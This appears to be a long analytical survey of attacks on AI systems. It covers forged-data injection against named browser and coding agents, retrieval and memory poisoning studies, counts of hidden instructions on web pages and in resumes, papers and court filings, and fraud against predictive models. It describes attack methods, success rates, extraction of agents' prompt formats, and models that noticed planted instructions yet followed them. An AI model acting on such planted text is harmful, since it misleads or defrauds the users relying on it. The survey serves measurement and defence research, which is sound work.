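These tests mostly measure whether a model obeys instructions it shouldn't. An attacker can also leave the agent's task unchanged and falsify a fact the agent relies on. *SPA* (2026), which proposes a defence for agents, gives the example of a bank account number. An agent may follow the user's steps exactly and still send the money to the attacker, because the number came from a document the attacker wrote.

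Choi and colleagues forged details that are supposed to be harder to fake, such as the sender of an email. An email program supplies the sender's name, while the sender writes the message body, so an agent has good reason to trust the name more than the body. But the agent receives both as text, separated by punctuation. In an agent data injection attack, the attacker writes a message body that appears to end one email and start another from someone the victim trusts, so the model reads one email as two.

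If T is the trusted data and U the untrusted data, the attack succeeds when

model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I, T + A, U).

Ordinary software can defend against this trick by changing any punctuation that would break the format. Language models process the format less strictly, and the forgery worked about as well with curly quotation marks or even dollar signs in place of the correct marks.

Choi and colleagues built three attacks on released products. In the first, a product review imitated the entry for a "Read More" button but carried the ID number of the "Buy Now" button, so the agent pressed "Buy Now". The attack worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser, which number page items in a predictable order, but failed on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which uses random identifiers.

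The other two attacks worked against the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In one, a comment on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, appeared to come from a project's maintainer and led the agent to run the attacker's command. In the other, a proposed change to a project contained a forged record of a code check, so the agent approved code it had never examined. The agents ask the user before running a command, but they explain the request using the forged facts, so even a careful user could easily approve it.

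The team also ran 157 test cases on six models. Attacks using forged data succeeded in 31–43% of cases when the data was in JSON, a common format for structured data, and in 33–100% of cases when it was on web pages. The team then tested a complete agent that used GPT-5.2. Of 108 data injection attacks, 49.1% succeeded, compared with 0.2% of 935 attacks that planted instructions.

That gap probably exaggerates the difference between the two methods. The 935 attacks came from an existing public benchmark, which gave developers time to prepare for them, while the data injection attacks were new. The attacker must also know how the agent formats its data. Anyone can look this up for open-source tools, but for some commercial ones the researchers had to trick the model into revealing it.

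The most effective defence tracked where every piece of data came from. It stopped all the attacks, but the agent then completed only 36.5% of its ordinary tasks, down from 86.5%. When random tags were added to field names instead, the agent still completed 83.3% of its tasks, but 28.7% of the attacks succeeded.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports. The Hacker News, a security news site, found no public report of anyone using the method against real victims. One of the researchers told the site that the team hadn't heard of any released or planned fix.

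### Documents planted for one question

Planted text can also be a plain false statement, without instructions or forged formatting. Many assistants look up documents before they answer, a design called retrieval-augmented generation. A program called a retriever converts the question and every text in a database into lists of numbers, picks the few texts whose numbers best match the question's, and adds them to the model's context. An attacker who can add texts to the database can try to change the answer to one question without altering the model or its training data.

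Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, note that a planted text works only if the retriever selects it for the chosen question and the model gives the chosen answer after reading it. They wrote each text in two parts, one to meet each condition. In the main version of the attack, the attacker can't see the database or query either the retriever or the model.

PoisonedRAG tested 100 questions on each of three databases containing between 2.7 million and 8.8 million texts. With five planted texts per question, a system using Google's PaLM 2 gave the answer the attacker wanted 91–99% of the time. The lowest rate across all eight models was 88%. Giving the attacker full knowledge of the retriever made little difference to the results.

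Zou and colleagues also tried a broad attack, which planted strings of characters designed to be retrieved for any question. The retriever selected them nearly every time, but the model gave the attacker's answer to only 1–3% of the questions, so getting a text retrieved isn't enough to control the model's answer. Filling the context with gibberish could still stop the model from answering correctly.

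The experiment's design helped the targeted attacker. The retriever passed five texts to the model, and the attacker had planted five, so the model often read only planted texts. The attack succeeded less often when the retriever passed on more texts than the attacker had planted. The attacker also knew the exact wording of the question, which is realistic for "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" but less realistic for a question that one particular clerk has yet to type. *Confundo* (2026) reports that even slight rephrasing can halve the effect of such attacks.

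Researchers disagree about whether a large database offers protection. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) cites an attempt to reproduce PoisonedRAG in which the attack succeeded less often as the database grew from tens of documents to over a thousand. This decline is hard to reconcile with success rates above 90% in databases of millions of texts. The retriever and the subject of the documents may matter more than database size.

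Other attacks use fewer texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limited the attacker to one text per question and still manipulated the answers effectively. *DenialRAG* (2026) also plants a single document, which states the correct answer, denies it and explains why the false one is right. Its success varied greatly across the eight models tested, and different attacks worked best on different models.

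Some of these attacks may even work better on more capable models. *InceptionRAG* (2026) spreads the false evidence over several documents, so the model has to connect them to reach the attacker's conclusion. The attack succeeded 80–90% of the time on three commercial models, and larger models were more vulnerable than smaller ones, apparently because they are better at connecting the documents.

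Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, warn that attack success rates can mislead, because a reply that quotes the attacker's answer in order to reject it could count as a success. Zou and colleagues used a measure with this weakness, but when they checked results by hand on one dataset, the success rates fell by at most eight percentage points. Dahal and Xiong also found that a defended system can produce the attacker's answer in cases where the undefended system didn't.

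In these attacks, the attacker chooses a question and an answer but not who asks. If the text is planted in a public database, everyone who asks the question gets the false answer. To reach only one company's staff, the attacker has to get a document into that company's collection, which may require an insider.

### False memories

Some assistants save facts about a user and draw on them in later conversations. An attacker who gets a false entry into this memory can influence one person's answers long after the conversation in which it was planted. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, divide the attack into three stages. The assistant must save the false entry, retrieve it in a later conversation, and act on it. The overall chance of success is

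P(saved) × P(retrieved, if saved) × P(used, if retrieved).

For example, with invented chances of 90%, 80% and 70%, the attack succeeds about half the time, even though each stage usually works.

The attacker can't see the victim's memory or later conversations, and can only plant text in something the assistant will read, such as a web page or a shared document. The researchers used one language model to propose wordings and another to criticise the failures, until they had a template that worked with many documents and many false memories. They tested the template on 700 combinations of a document and a goal. The goal was to change the user's apparent preferences or beliefs in 500 combinations, and an agent's actions in the other 200.

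GPT-5.5 saved the false entry in up to 99.8% of tests and Kimi-K2.6 in up to 95%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for only 15 of the 200 goals that involved actions. Pulipaka and colleagues tested the later stages separately from the first, so that models which rarely saved the entry still produced enough data. For systems in which a separate program decides what to save, they put the whole attack's success rate at 41–74% for preferences and beliefs, and at up to 66% for actions closely related to the planted goal. The later conversations and the agent's environment were simulated, so these figures don't account for how likely a real victim is to open the document or raise the right subject.

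*MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents and found that poisoned memories moved 55–67% of their responses towards the attacker's target. Without poison, the agents completed 91–97% of their tasks correctly. False entries did more damage when they arrived through a tool or another agent than through the user's own messages.

Success rates reported in earlier tests may be too high. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) discusses an attack that reportedly saved its false entries more than 95% of the time and achieved its goal in over 70% of cases on most datasets, but says those tests were run largely in idealised or controlled settings.

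Better protection against prompt injection won't necessarily stop memory poisoning. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that existing defences only partly cover it. The paper also found that agents which save and retrieve memories more readily are better at long tasks but easier to poison. Memory poisoning also has a commercial use, and some companies already publish links that alter what a visitor's assistant remembers.

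## Counts of hidden instructions on the web and in documents

Instructions planted for AI models are rare on the public web. One large search found them on about 8 pages per million, and most weren't aimed at anyone in particular. Such instructions are far more common in documents whose authors want a decision from the reader, such as resumes. These counts measure how often people plant instructions, and only a few experiments have tested whether models obey them.

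### A search of 1.2 billion web addresses

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their sample covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites).

The researchers searched for fixed phrases because machine-learning detectors would have been too expensive to run on that many pages. They took phrases from research papers, company reports and public demonstrations, then swapped in synonyms to catch variations, such as telling a model to forget its commands rather than ignore its instructions. The final list had 3,963 phrases.

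The search returned 27,860 matches. Many came from tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, so two reviewers sorted the matches, judging similar ones as a group and the rest one by one. They kept a match only if the text worked as an instruction to an automated reader. This left 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, which gives

9,676 / 1,200,000,000 ≈ 0.000008, or about 8 pages per million.

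The reviewers rejected 57% of the matches, so counting keyword matches alone would have given more than twice as many instructions. The 9,676 pages belong to only 285 hosts, an average of 34 pages each.

### Who planted the text, and what it asks for

Site operators had planted 81% of the 12,075 instructions on their own sites. More than half of these were in HTTP headers, which servers send with a page but browsers don't display. Another 18% were in material that outsiders supply to a platform, such as job adverts. Only 2% were in comments and similar posts, on 127 pages. Few people therefore seem to be planting instructions in comment sections, which Graf and colleagues considered as a route for poisoning training data.

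The number of pages overstates the number of people involved, because an operator can add a line to every page of a site with one change. Counting each operator's site once and each page of outside material once gives 179 + 2,058 + 127, or about 2,400 separate decisions. The true number is probably lower, since one person can post many adverts.

To study the purposes of the instructions, Khodayari and colleagues added 3,312 more from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected computers. The researchers found these additions by searching directly for the phrases, so they don't help estimate how common the practice is. The table covers all 15,387 instructions, some of which have more than one purpose.

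| Purpose | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, for example by making it output random numbers | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the task for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Improve the reputation of a product, site or person | 1,521 | 139 |
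| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Most of the disruptive text is aimed at programs that collect web content in bulk. It is broad in all three senses, because the site owner doesn't care which model reads the page, what task it is doing or exactly how it fails. The next two rows are defensive. For example, a site owner may add an instruction to a sign-up form telling any AI system to include a certain word in its answer, to detect when a machine has filled it in. It seems a stretch to call this an attack.

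The 1,521 attempts to improve a reputation do have a chosen outcome, but nearly all were written for any model that reads the page, whoever runs it. They appear on 1,257 pages, which would be about one page per million in Common Crawl even if all of them came from there. One site seems to account for over a third of the attempts, with 541 copies of a demand that models cite it as the authoritative source.

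The 48 instructions that promote a job candidate are closer to targeted attacks, because the author has one application in mind. The 13 attempts at data theft are meant to make any model that reads the page reveal its confidential instructions or other secrets.

The counts also look more impressive than they are because many instructions reuse the same wording. Khodayari and colleagues sorted the 15,387 instructions into 363 templates, 54 of which cover 95% of cases. One template, which tells the model to repeat a fixed string endlessly, appears on 1,018 of the 2,042 hosts. Shared software or copied settings may explain this better than independent decisions to use the same template.

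### How often models obey web instructions

Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether the text they had collected works. They picked 100 different instructions and gave 13 models the pages containing them, each in four formats, for a total of

100 × 4 × 13 = 5,200 trials.

The model's task in every trial was to summarise the page, but in 81 trials (1.6%) it followed the planted instruction instead. The two commercial models did so in 5 of 800 trials, and the smallest open models in 50 of 1,200.

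Models followed the hidden instructions in 3.9% of trials when they received the page as plain text, and in 1.1% when they received the page's code. The code shows that a passage is invisible to human readers, while in plain text it looks like any other sentence. But the rate for code was also lower partly because some models could not handle long pages of code and produced no usable answer in 20% of those trials.

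In six trials, the model warned that the page contained a planted instruction and followed it anyway.

The success rates are far below those of many laboratory attacks described earlier, partly because most of the web text is crude and nobody had adapted it to a particular model. The test also covered only summaries, and an agent that can send email or spend money might respond differently. A single successful attack on such an agent could do its user much more harm than a spoiled summary would.

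### Google's scan and Forcepoint's ten cases

In April 2026, Google published its own study of Common Crawl. Its researchers searched for well-known phrases, used Gemini to judge the intent of each match, and checked the results by hand. Many of the instructions were pranks, such as telling an AI assistant to change its tone. Others promoted a business, asked AI systems to stay away, or sent them to a page that never finishes loading.

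Google found a small number of attempts to steal data and several to delete a user's files. Most seemed to be experiments or pranks by individual site owners. It saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers published in 2025, and concluded that attackers weren't yet using that research at scale.

Google also reported that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, without saying how many there were. Chance could easily explain a 32% rise from 25 cases to 33, but not one from 2,500 to 3,300. If the figure counts pages, the owner of one large site could also have caused much of the increase.

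Archived copies of the pages that Khodayari and colleagues found suggest slower growth than Google's figure, at least for planted instructions of all kinds. Of the pages with a copy from three months earlier, 93% already contained an instruction. For copies from a year earlier, the figure was 66%. The two results are compatible because they cover different periods and Google's figure is for malicious text only. The archived copies also show that a single scan mostly counts old text that nobody has removed, so it doesn't measure the number of new attacks per month.

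Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, published in the same week as Google's report, describes cases that the security company Forcepoint found on live sites. Two involved money. One page contained a PayPal link and step-by-step directions for an agent to pay $5,000. Another was written to send agents to a donation page run by the payment company Stripe.

Sewani argues that the exact amount and steps in the PayPal text show that it is a working weapon and not a test. He may be right about the intent of the text's writer, but he reports no payment by any agent. The writer also chose the outcome of the attack without having a particular victim in mind. Several of the other eight cases look more like jokes, including a request for a poem about corn.

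Sewani also takes shared wording across sites as a sign of organised tools, but people can just as easily copy a phrase from a blog post. Khodayari and colleagues say their data don't show coordination. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

### Hidden text in resumes

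Unlike a web page, which any model may read for any purpose, a resume has a known author who wants a particular decision. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 196,682 resumes from hireEZ, a recruitment software company. Their detector flagged 2,030 of them (1.03%) as containing hidden text meant to influence automated screening.

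The detector first uses simple rules to find text that a person would struggle to see, such as white letters on a white page. GPT-5 then classifies each passage as an attempt at manipulation or an accident, such as a leftover watermark. To measure the detector's errors, Zhang and colleagues ran 62,029 of the resumes through a second detector, which compares a picture of each page with the text that software extracts from the file. They then checked samples by hand.

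| Flagged by | Resumes | Checked by hand | Genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Main detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Second detector only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

The main detector flagged 793 of these resumes, and an estimated 517 + 0.6 × 276 ≈ 683 of them were genuine. This is a precision of 86.1%. If the same precision holds for the whole collection, the number of genuine cases is

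2,030 × 0.861 ≈ 1,750, or 0.89% of resumes.

The main detector also missed 41 genuine cases that the second one caught. Allowing for misses at the same rate raises the estimate to about 0.94%.

Cases that both detectors missed are harder to allow for. The check found none in a sample of 100, but that is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, or over 1,800 of the 61,151 resumes. That is more than twice as many genuine cases as the two detectors found together. The best estimate is therefore about 0.9%, but the check can't rule out around 4%. Zhang and colleagues call their 1% a conservative lower bound, but it includes the false alarms, so that isn't quite right.

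### Mostly keywords, and mostly an old trick

More than 90% of the hidden text contains no instructions, only material such as lists of skills or requirements copied from the job advert, which can raise a candidate's score in any system that matches keywords. Zhang and colleagues count this as prompt injection, but the definition used here requires planted instructions. Only about 140 of the 2,030 resumes meet it, or roughly 7 in 10,000 of all resumes examined.

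Applicants were also hiding keywords before employers commonly used language models to read resumes. In the older of the two collections, the share of flagged resumes was between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023. It rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell back to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. These figures fit a temporary peak better than the noticeable increase over the past one to two years that the researchers describe. However, the monthly number of flagged resumes kept rising in the newer collection because total applications grew.

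Explicit instructions may be becoming more common. They made up 9.5% of flagged cases in the newer collection, which starts in July 2024, and 4.3% in the older one. The applicants came from many professions and levels of experience, and no large group had a rate far from the average.

Zhang and colleagues found none of the computer-optimised gibberish that researchers use in some laboratory attacks. All the instructions they found were ordinary sentences, and around 60% combined several well-known tricks. However, the detector might have dismissed hidden gibberish as a file-conversion error, so the study may have missed some.

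Even at 7 in 10,000, instructions are nearly 90 times as common in resumes as on web pages. The two studies used different methods, so the exact ratio means little. But a large difference would make sense if people plant instructions mainly where they think a model will make a decision that affects them.

### Whether resume prompts work

Zhang and colleagues had no hiring decisions to examine, and they chose not to test attacks on live systems. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled test in which two models ranked ten invented candidates for an IT support job. Some resumes included either a sentence praising the candidate or a direct instruction to rank the candidate first.

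When only one of ten equally qualified candidates had the added text in their resume, that candidate rose by the following number of places on average.

| Model | Praise | Direct instruction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.6 | 2.4 |

The benefit shrank as more candidates did the same, as expected when only one can rank first. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it almost disappeared once about 80% of them had done so. At the current rate, however, an applicant who cheats would rarely compete with another who does. If 1% of applicants cheat, independently of one another, the chance that none of the other nine in a group of ten cheats is 0.99⁹, or about 91%.

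Baxi and colleagues also tested a mixed group, half with ten years of experience and half with five. With a direct instruction, a less experienced candidate rose 6.5 places on DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2.6 on GPT-4o-mini. Everyone in the test met the job's minimum requirement, so an unqualified applicant might gain less.

The trick can therefore work on those two models when the text reaches them intact. Many recruitment systems first sort a resume into fields such as skills and education, which may remove the instruction. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is one reason applicants prefer hidden keywords.

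*ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) reports that every attack succeeded against an undefended screening system. However, the resumes were synthetic, and the screener was a simulation designed to follow instructions that reached it. The result helps compare defences but doesn't show how often attacks succeed against real employers' systems.

### Research papers with messages for the reviewer

Some academics use language models to help review papers, although many journals and conferences restrict this. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists instructions to AI reviewers found in papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post manuscripts. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) puts the total at 18 papers and says the text was often white or microscopic.

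Ten of the eighteen papers asked only for a positive review, and seven of those used the same sentence. Three asked the model to recommend acceptance, two asked for both, and the rest gave longer directions on how to praise the work. Eighteen is the number of papers found, not a rate, and it doesn't show how many of them reached an AI reviewer.

The effect on reviews is uncertain. *Publish to Perish* (2025) added one of the real hidden prompts to two papers and had GPT-4o review each five times. The average ratings were 8.7 and 8, but the reviews still listed weaknesses as well as strengths. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* describes larger tests in which some AI reviewers were highly vulnerable and others considerably more resistant.

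An author can also refine the wording before submitting. *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) compares a fixed instruction with one that the attacker improves by testing it repeatedly on a substitute reviewer, and finds that the improved version raises scores more reliably. The same sentence recurs in the arXiv papers, which suggests that most of those authors copied it without refining it.

### Filings that addressed a court's AI

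In July 2026, a plaintiff in Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group, who had no lawyer, filed a motion in a Connecticut court with instructions in tiny white type. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the text instructed any AI model to agree with the filing and help reverse an earlier decision by the chief clerk. Ifrah Law's *In the Age of AI, Litigators Must Read Between the Lines* describes it as apparently the first confirmed attack of this kind on an American court.

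The attempt could not have worked, because the court doesn't use AI to process documents. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* reports that someone at the court noticed unusual white space and found the text. The plaintiff called it an "audit" of the court's systems. The judge let the lawsuit continue but banned the plaintiff from filing documents electronically. When 404 Media gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a ruling, the response went against the plaintiff. When asked about hidden instructions, ChatGPT responded that it had noticed and ignored them.

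The Connecticut case is the clearest example of a targeted attack in this section, because the plaintiff chose the outcome, the document and the court. The OECD's monitor includes it, as *Plaintiff Sanctioned for Attempted AI Prompt Injection in Connecticut Court* (2026), even though there was no AI system to mislead. A record of attempts therefore can't be treated as a record of harm.

In a similar case in Brazil, where the court does use AI tools, two lawyers hid white text in a petition telling the court's system not to challenge it, according to Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* (2026). The court discovered the text and fined them.

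### Links that add a company to an assistant's memory

Companies have also tried to influence what assistants remember about them. Microsoft (2026) spent 60 days reviewing links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, designed to plant promotional entries in an assistant's memory. Microsoft calls this practice "AI Recommendation Poisoning".

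The links typically sit behind a button that offers to summarise a page. Clicking it opens the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled message, which contains a request for the summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The assistant receives this as the user's own message, so it has less reason to treat the instruction as suspect than if the same words had appeared on the page.

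All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that add such buttons to a website. The tools' makers advertise them as a way to get more recommendations from AI systems.

The 50 prompts show that the practice exists but not how common it is. Microsoft doesn't say how many links it examined in total, how many people clicked, or how many assistants saved the entry. It says that success varied between assistants and over time, and that several previously reported attacks no longer worked on its own Copilot.

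The report shows that the companies chose the outcome, but not that they chose the victims. Some prompts narrowed the inputs slightly, such as a request to be treated as the preferred source on cryptocurrency and finance. An employee who emailed the same link to one important buyer would also be choosing the victim. Some links did arrive by email, but Microsoft doesn't report whether the senders chose individual recipients.

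### Which of these cases are targeted

The table applies the three senses of "targeted" to the main groups. The counts are in different units, so they can't be added together.

| Planted text | Count | Chosen outcome? | Chosen input? | Chosen victim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text that disrupts AI systems | 8,894 instructions | No | No | No |
| Web text that improves a reputation | 1,521 instructions | Yes | Rarely | No |
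| Web text that asks agents for money | 2 sites | Yes | No | No |
| Hidden text in resumes | 2,030 flagged resumes | Yes | Yes, the applicant's resume | In part, the employers who receive it |
| Hidden text for reviewers | 18 papers | Yes | Yes, the author's paper | In part, whoever reviews it |
| Hidden text in the Connecticut motion | 1 lawsuit | Yes | Yes, the motion | Yes, the court |
| Links that alter an assistant's memory | 50 prompts | Yes | In part, some name a topic | No, as far as is known |

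Hidden instructions in resumes, papers and court filings count as targeted, and even highly targeted, because each attack is limited to one document. The attackers don't need to research anyone or break into anything, since the other side has asked for the document and they can reuse the same few words for every employer or journal. This takes much less effort than the targeted attacks Herley had in mind.

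Hidden instructions in a resume are also a narrow kind of targeting, because applicants can only influence how a model assesses their own resumes. None of these counts includes a confirmed case like the clerk's false account number, where an outsider changes the answer to someone else's question.

### What the counts miss

Private email is the largest gap in these counts. The attacks on Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot described earlier arrived as a calendar invitation and an email, and web archives don't include either. Microsoft did look at email traffic, but only for links to AI assistants. If an attacker put instructions in the body of an email and sent it to a thousand chosen people, the attack would not appear in any of the figures above.

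Common Crawl also skips pages that require a login, which excludes most social media. Google says people have observed prompt injections on social media and that it plans a separate study. Customer-support systems often require a login too, and they may have access to account details and payments, so data theft would be more rewarding there than on an open web page.

A site can also show its instructions only to visitors it recognises as AI agents. Khodayari and colleagues note that an ordinary crawler would then receive a harmless page. This would especially suit a careful attacker.

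Searches for known phrases miss other languages, disguised spelling, unfamiliar wording and text inside images. To see how much this could matter, suppose the phrase list catches a share s of all the pages with planted instructions. The true rate would then be

8 / s pages per million,

which is 16 if the list catches half of them and 80 if it catches a tenth. Nobody has measured s, so Khodayari and colleagues present their count as a lower bound.

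The resume study suggests how badly such methods can do when the planted text doesn't look like an instruction. Zhang and colleagues tried three general-purpose detectors on 10,000 resumes, 100 of which had confirmed hidden text. Two caught only 5 and 7 of the 100. The third caught 87, but it flagged so many ordinary resumes that fewer than 1% of its alarms were genuine. The forged emails and false documents in the previous section would be at least as hard to find, because a wrong account number looks like any other account number. Subtler changes in wording can also work. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* cites research in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points.

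This weakens the finding that attacks on the web are unsophisticated, since a search for well-known phrases will mostly find people who use them. Google's result is still some evidence for that finding, because attackers could also have copied the advanced attacks that researchers published in 2025, and Google found little sign that anyone had put them on public pages. The result is much weaker evidence about attackers who write their own text and send it to one person.

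## Recorded attacks on deployed predictive models

People attack predictive models that companies rely on, but the documented methods are much cruder than laboratory methods. Fraudsters have worn wigs, blurred logos and sent millions of emails. Most wanted a particular outcome and cared little who was harmed.

### Claiming benefits in someone else's name

ID.me checks people's identities for US government agencies, partly by comparing a selfie with the photo on an identity document. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the company found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. Some people wore masks, and others submitted deepfakes or pictures and videos of someone else. They wanted unemployment benefits that several states were paying during the pandemic.

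That is more than 430 attempts a day, but one person can make many attempts. The figure is also ID.me's own count and includes only the attempts it caught. Calculating the rate of attempts and the rate of success would require the number of honest applicants and the number of cheats who got through.

Eric Jaklitsch of New Jersey filed at least 180 false claims in California between October 2020 and December 2021, according to *New Jersey Man Sentenced to 6.75 Years in Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of California. He used names and Social Security numbers from the dark web, sought over $7.5 million and caused losses of at least $3.4 million. The losses average about $19,000 per claim, including claims that failed. In Herley's terms, each stolen identity was worth far more than the effort of faking a driving licence and wearing a wig.

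This case is a doubtful example of evading face recognition, though Vassilev and colleagues list it as one. Weiss (2022), in *California Identity System Failed to Recognize Fraudster in a Wig*, points out that Jaklitsch put his own face on the fake licences, so the face comparison was right to match them to his selfies. The rest of the system failed by accepting fake licences and by not noticing that applicants of different ages and sexes all had the same face and red wig. He may have hoped that the wig would hide him from a search for repeated faces, though wearing the same one every time seems poorly suited to that.

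ID.me's own investigators identified him and referred the case to federal law enforcement. Frank on Fraud, a blog about the fraud industry, reports that he reused phone numbers and licence formats and had the benefit cards sent to a single address. It also reports that the investigation began in December 2020, which would mean he kept filing claims for another year. Early accounts gave 78 claims and about $900,000 in payments, so the known size of the fraud more than doubled before his sentencing. Vassilev and colleagues' figure of $2.5 million for the scheme also dates from the early stage.

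In February 2025, the trade news site Biometric Update reported figures from iProov, which sells face verification. Attacks with face-swap software, which replaces one face with another, had risen 300% from 2023, a fourfold increase. Attackers were increasingly targeting systems with liveness detection, a check that a real person is in front of the camera. iProov also counted some 24,000 sellers of attack tools. But iProov has a commercial interest in the problem, and as with Google's 32% rise, the percentage means little without the number of attacks behind it. The figures also don't show whether the growth continued through 2025 and 2026.

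### Phishing pages that confused a detector

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues asked a leading security company what its analysts were seeing, to find out whether criminals use the methods that researchers study. The company sells a detector for phishing pages, which imitate a real company's website to steal passwords. The detector runs several image models on a picture of each page, including one that identifies logos and another that detects login forms. It blocks or allows most pages automatically and sends uncertain cases to human analysts.

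In July 2022, the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of inputs. Its results were uncertain for 9,174 pages connected with the 40 most commonly imitated web domains. Two of the researchers reviewed 4,600 of these pages, stopping once they had found 100 that could be deliberate attempts to confuse the models. Most of the other pages they reviewed were unlike anything in the training data, for instance because a company had changed its logo.

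Vassilev and colleagues repeat the figure of 100 out of 4,600 without mentioning that the researchers had decided in advance to stop at 100. The ratio, about 2%, applies only to pages that left the detector uncertain, so the sample consists of attacks that partly worked. Pages that fooled the detector completely or failed completely would have been confidently labelled "harmless" or "phishing" and would not have reached an analyst.

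The tricks were simple. Of the 100 pages, 25 altered the style of the company's name, 23 blurred the logo, 20 used cropping, 16 left out the company's name, 13 left out the logo and only 3 used masking. The full list adds up to 147 because some pages combined several tricks. Many of these changes stop software from reading the words in a picture, and phishers have used them for decades.

None of this resembles the laboratory method of computing a faint change to every pixel. Apruzzese and colleagues add that they can't rule out computed changes, since one may look like a lucky guess and only the attacker knows which it was. But the phishers had little information to compute with. To learn whether the detector had flagged a phishing page, a phisher would have to subscribe to the company's product, visit the page and wait for its address to appear on a blocklist.

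Spammers on Facebook similarly have to get past checks for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts and unusual activity before a content model's output matters. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which check stopped them. The check for automated behaviour also stops anyone who sends the site a rapid series of slightly different posts, as a black-box search requires.

Skilled people can evade phishing detectors if they get enough feedback. In a 2021 competition that Apruzzese and colleagues analysed, contestants had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors, which returned a score for every attempt. Four teams got every page past every detector. The third-placed contestant did it alone in 12 days, with 608 queries. The two winners used 320 queries but took 42 days, partly because they were waiting to see how their rivals did. Even 12 days is a lot of work compared with blurring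 a logo. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argues that the expensive part for a criminal is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious features in common, rather than computing the change that evades a detector.

### A spam filter, a virus scanner and a chatbot

Vassilev and colleagues report several large attempts around 2016 to poison Gmail's spam filter. Attackers sent millions of emails so that the filter would later let their malicious mail through. Their account doesn't establish that the filter's decisions changed, so it is better evidence that attackers tried than that they succeeded.

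Another poisoning case involved VirusTotal, a service that collects and classifies suspicious files. Someone ran a piece of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, through metame, a tool that rewrites a program's code into different-looking variants. According to the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID, 2023), researchers at the security company McAfee discovered the case. They noticed that the supposedly different files all had the same compile time, which is when the code was turned into a working program. Many of the variants wouldn't run, but detectors still assigned them to the ransomware family.

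The documented error was that broken files were labeled as a dangerous ransomware family. Vassilev and colleagues call this the misclassification of a ransomware family, which makes it sound as though real ransomware was going undetected. The wrong labels could still harm a detector that learns from them, but neither account mentions a computer where working ransomware went unnoticed or an innocent program was blocked. The motive is also unknown, because a researcher testing the scanners would have left much the same trace as a criminal.

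Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, was generative rather than predictive, but Vassilev and colleagues give it as their first real-world example of poisoning. Tay learned from its conversations as they happened, and it behaved so badly that Microsoft took it down within 24 hours. Its posts were public, so nobody needed to investigate.

### Why systems that keep learning recur

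Poisoning is difficult for an outsider because it requires some control over the training data. Strangers had that control over Gmail's filter, VirusTotal's classifier and Tay because all three kept learning after release from what people sent them. An attacker can't poison a model once its training has ended, but if the model is updated every week, the attacker can study how it behaves, send poisoned data, see what the next update changed and try again.

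The amount of poison an attacker needs depends on how much genuine material it is mixed with. If a filter trains on 100 million genuine emails at a time, an attacker has to send just over a million poisoned emails for them to make up 1% of the total. This may be why the attempts on Gmail were so large, and their size made them easy to notice. The focused attack on SpamBayes used only 300 emails, which would be a negligible share of Gmail's traffic but could affect a filter trained on one company's mail.

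Operators can't simply stop retraining, because spam and malicious software keep changing and an old model gradually gets worse. They can inspect new data before training on it, but this makes them slower to react to genuine changes.

Three cases aren't enough to show that attackers prefer systems that keep learning. Operators watch these systems closely and can compare one week's behaviour with the last, so they are more likely to notice an attack. Attackers may also have poisoned datasets that companies used only once, where nobody had a reason to look.

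### Which of the attacks were targeted

| Case | Chosen outcome? | Chosen input? | Chosen victim? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts on ID.me | Yes, to pass as a named person | Yes, one application | In part, the person named and the state | Targeted, though almost any stolen identity would do |
| Phishing pages | Yes, to pass as harmless | No, any page that gets through | No | Broad, with a chosen outcome |
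| VirusTotal uploads | Probably | Yes, one ransomware family | No | Probably targeted |
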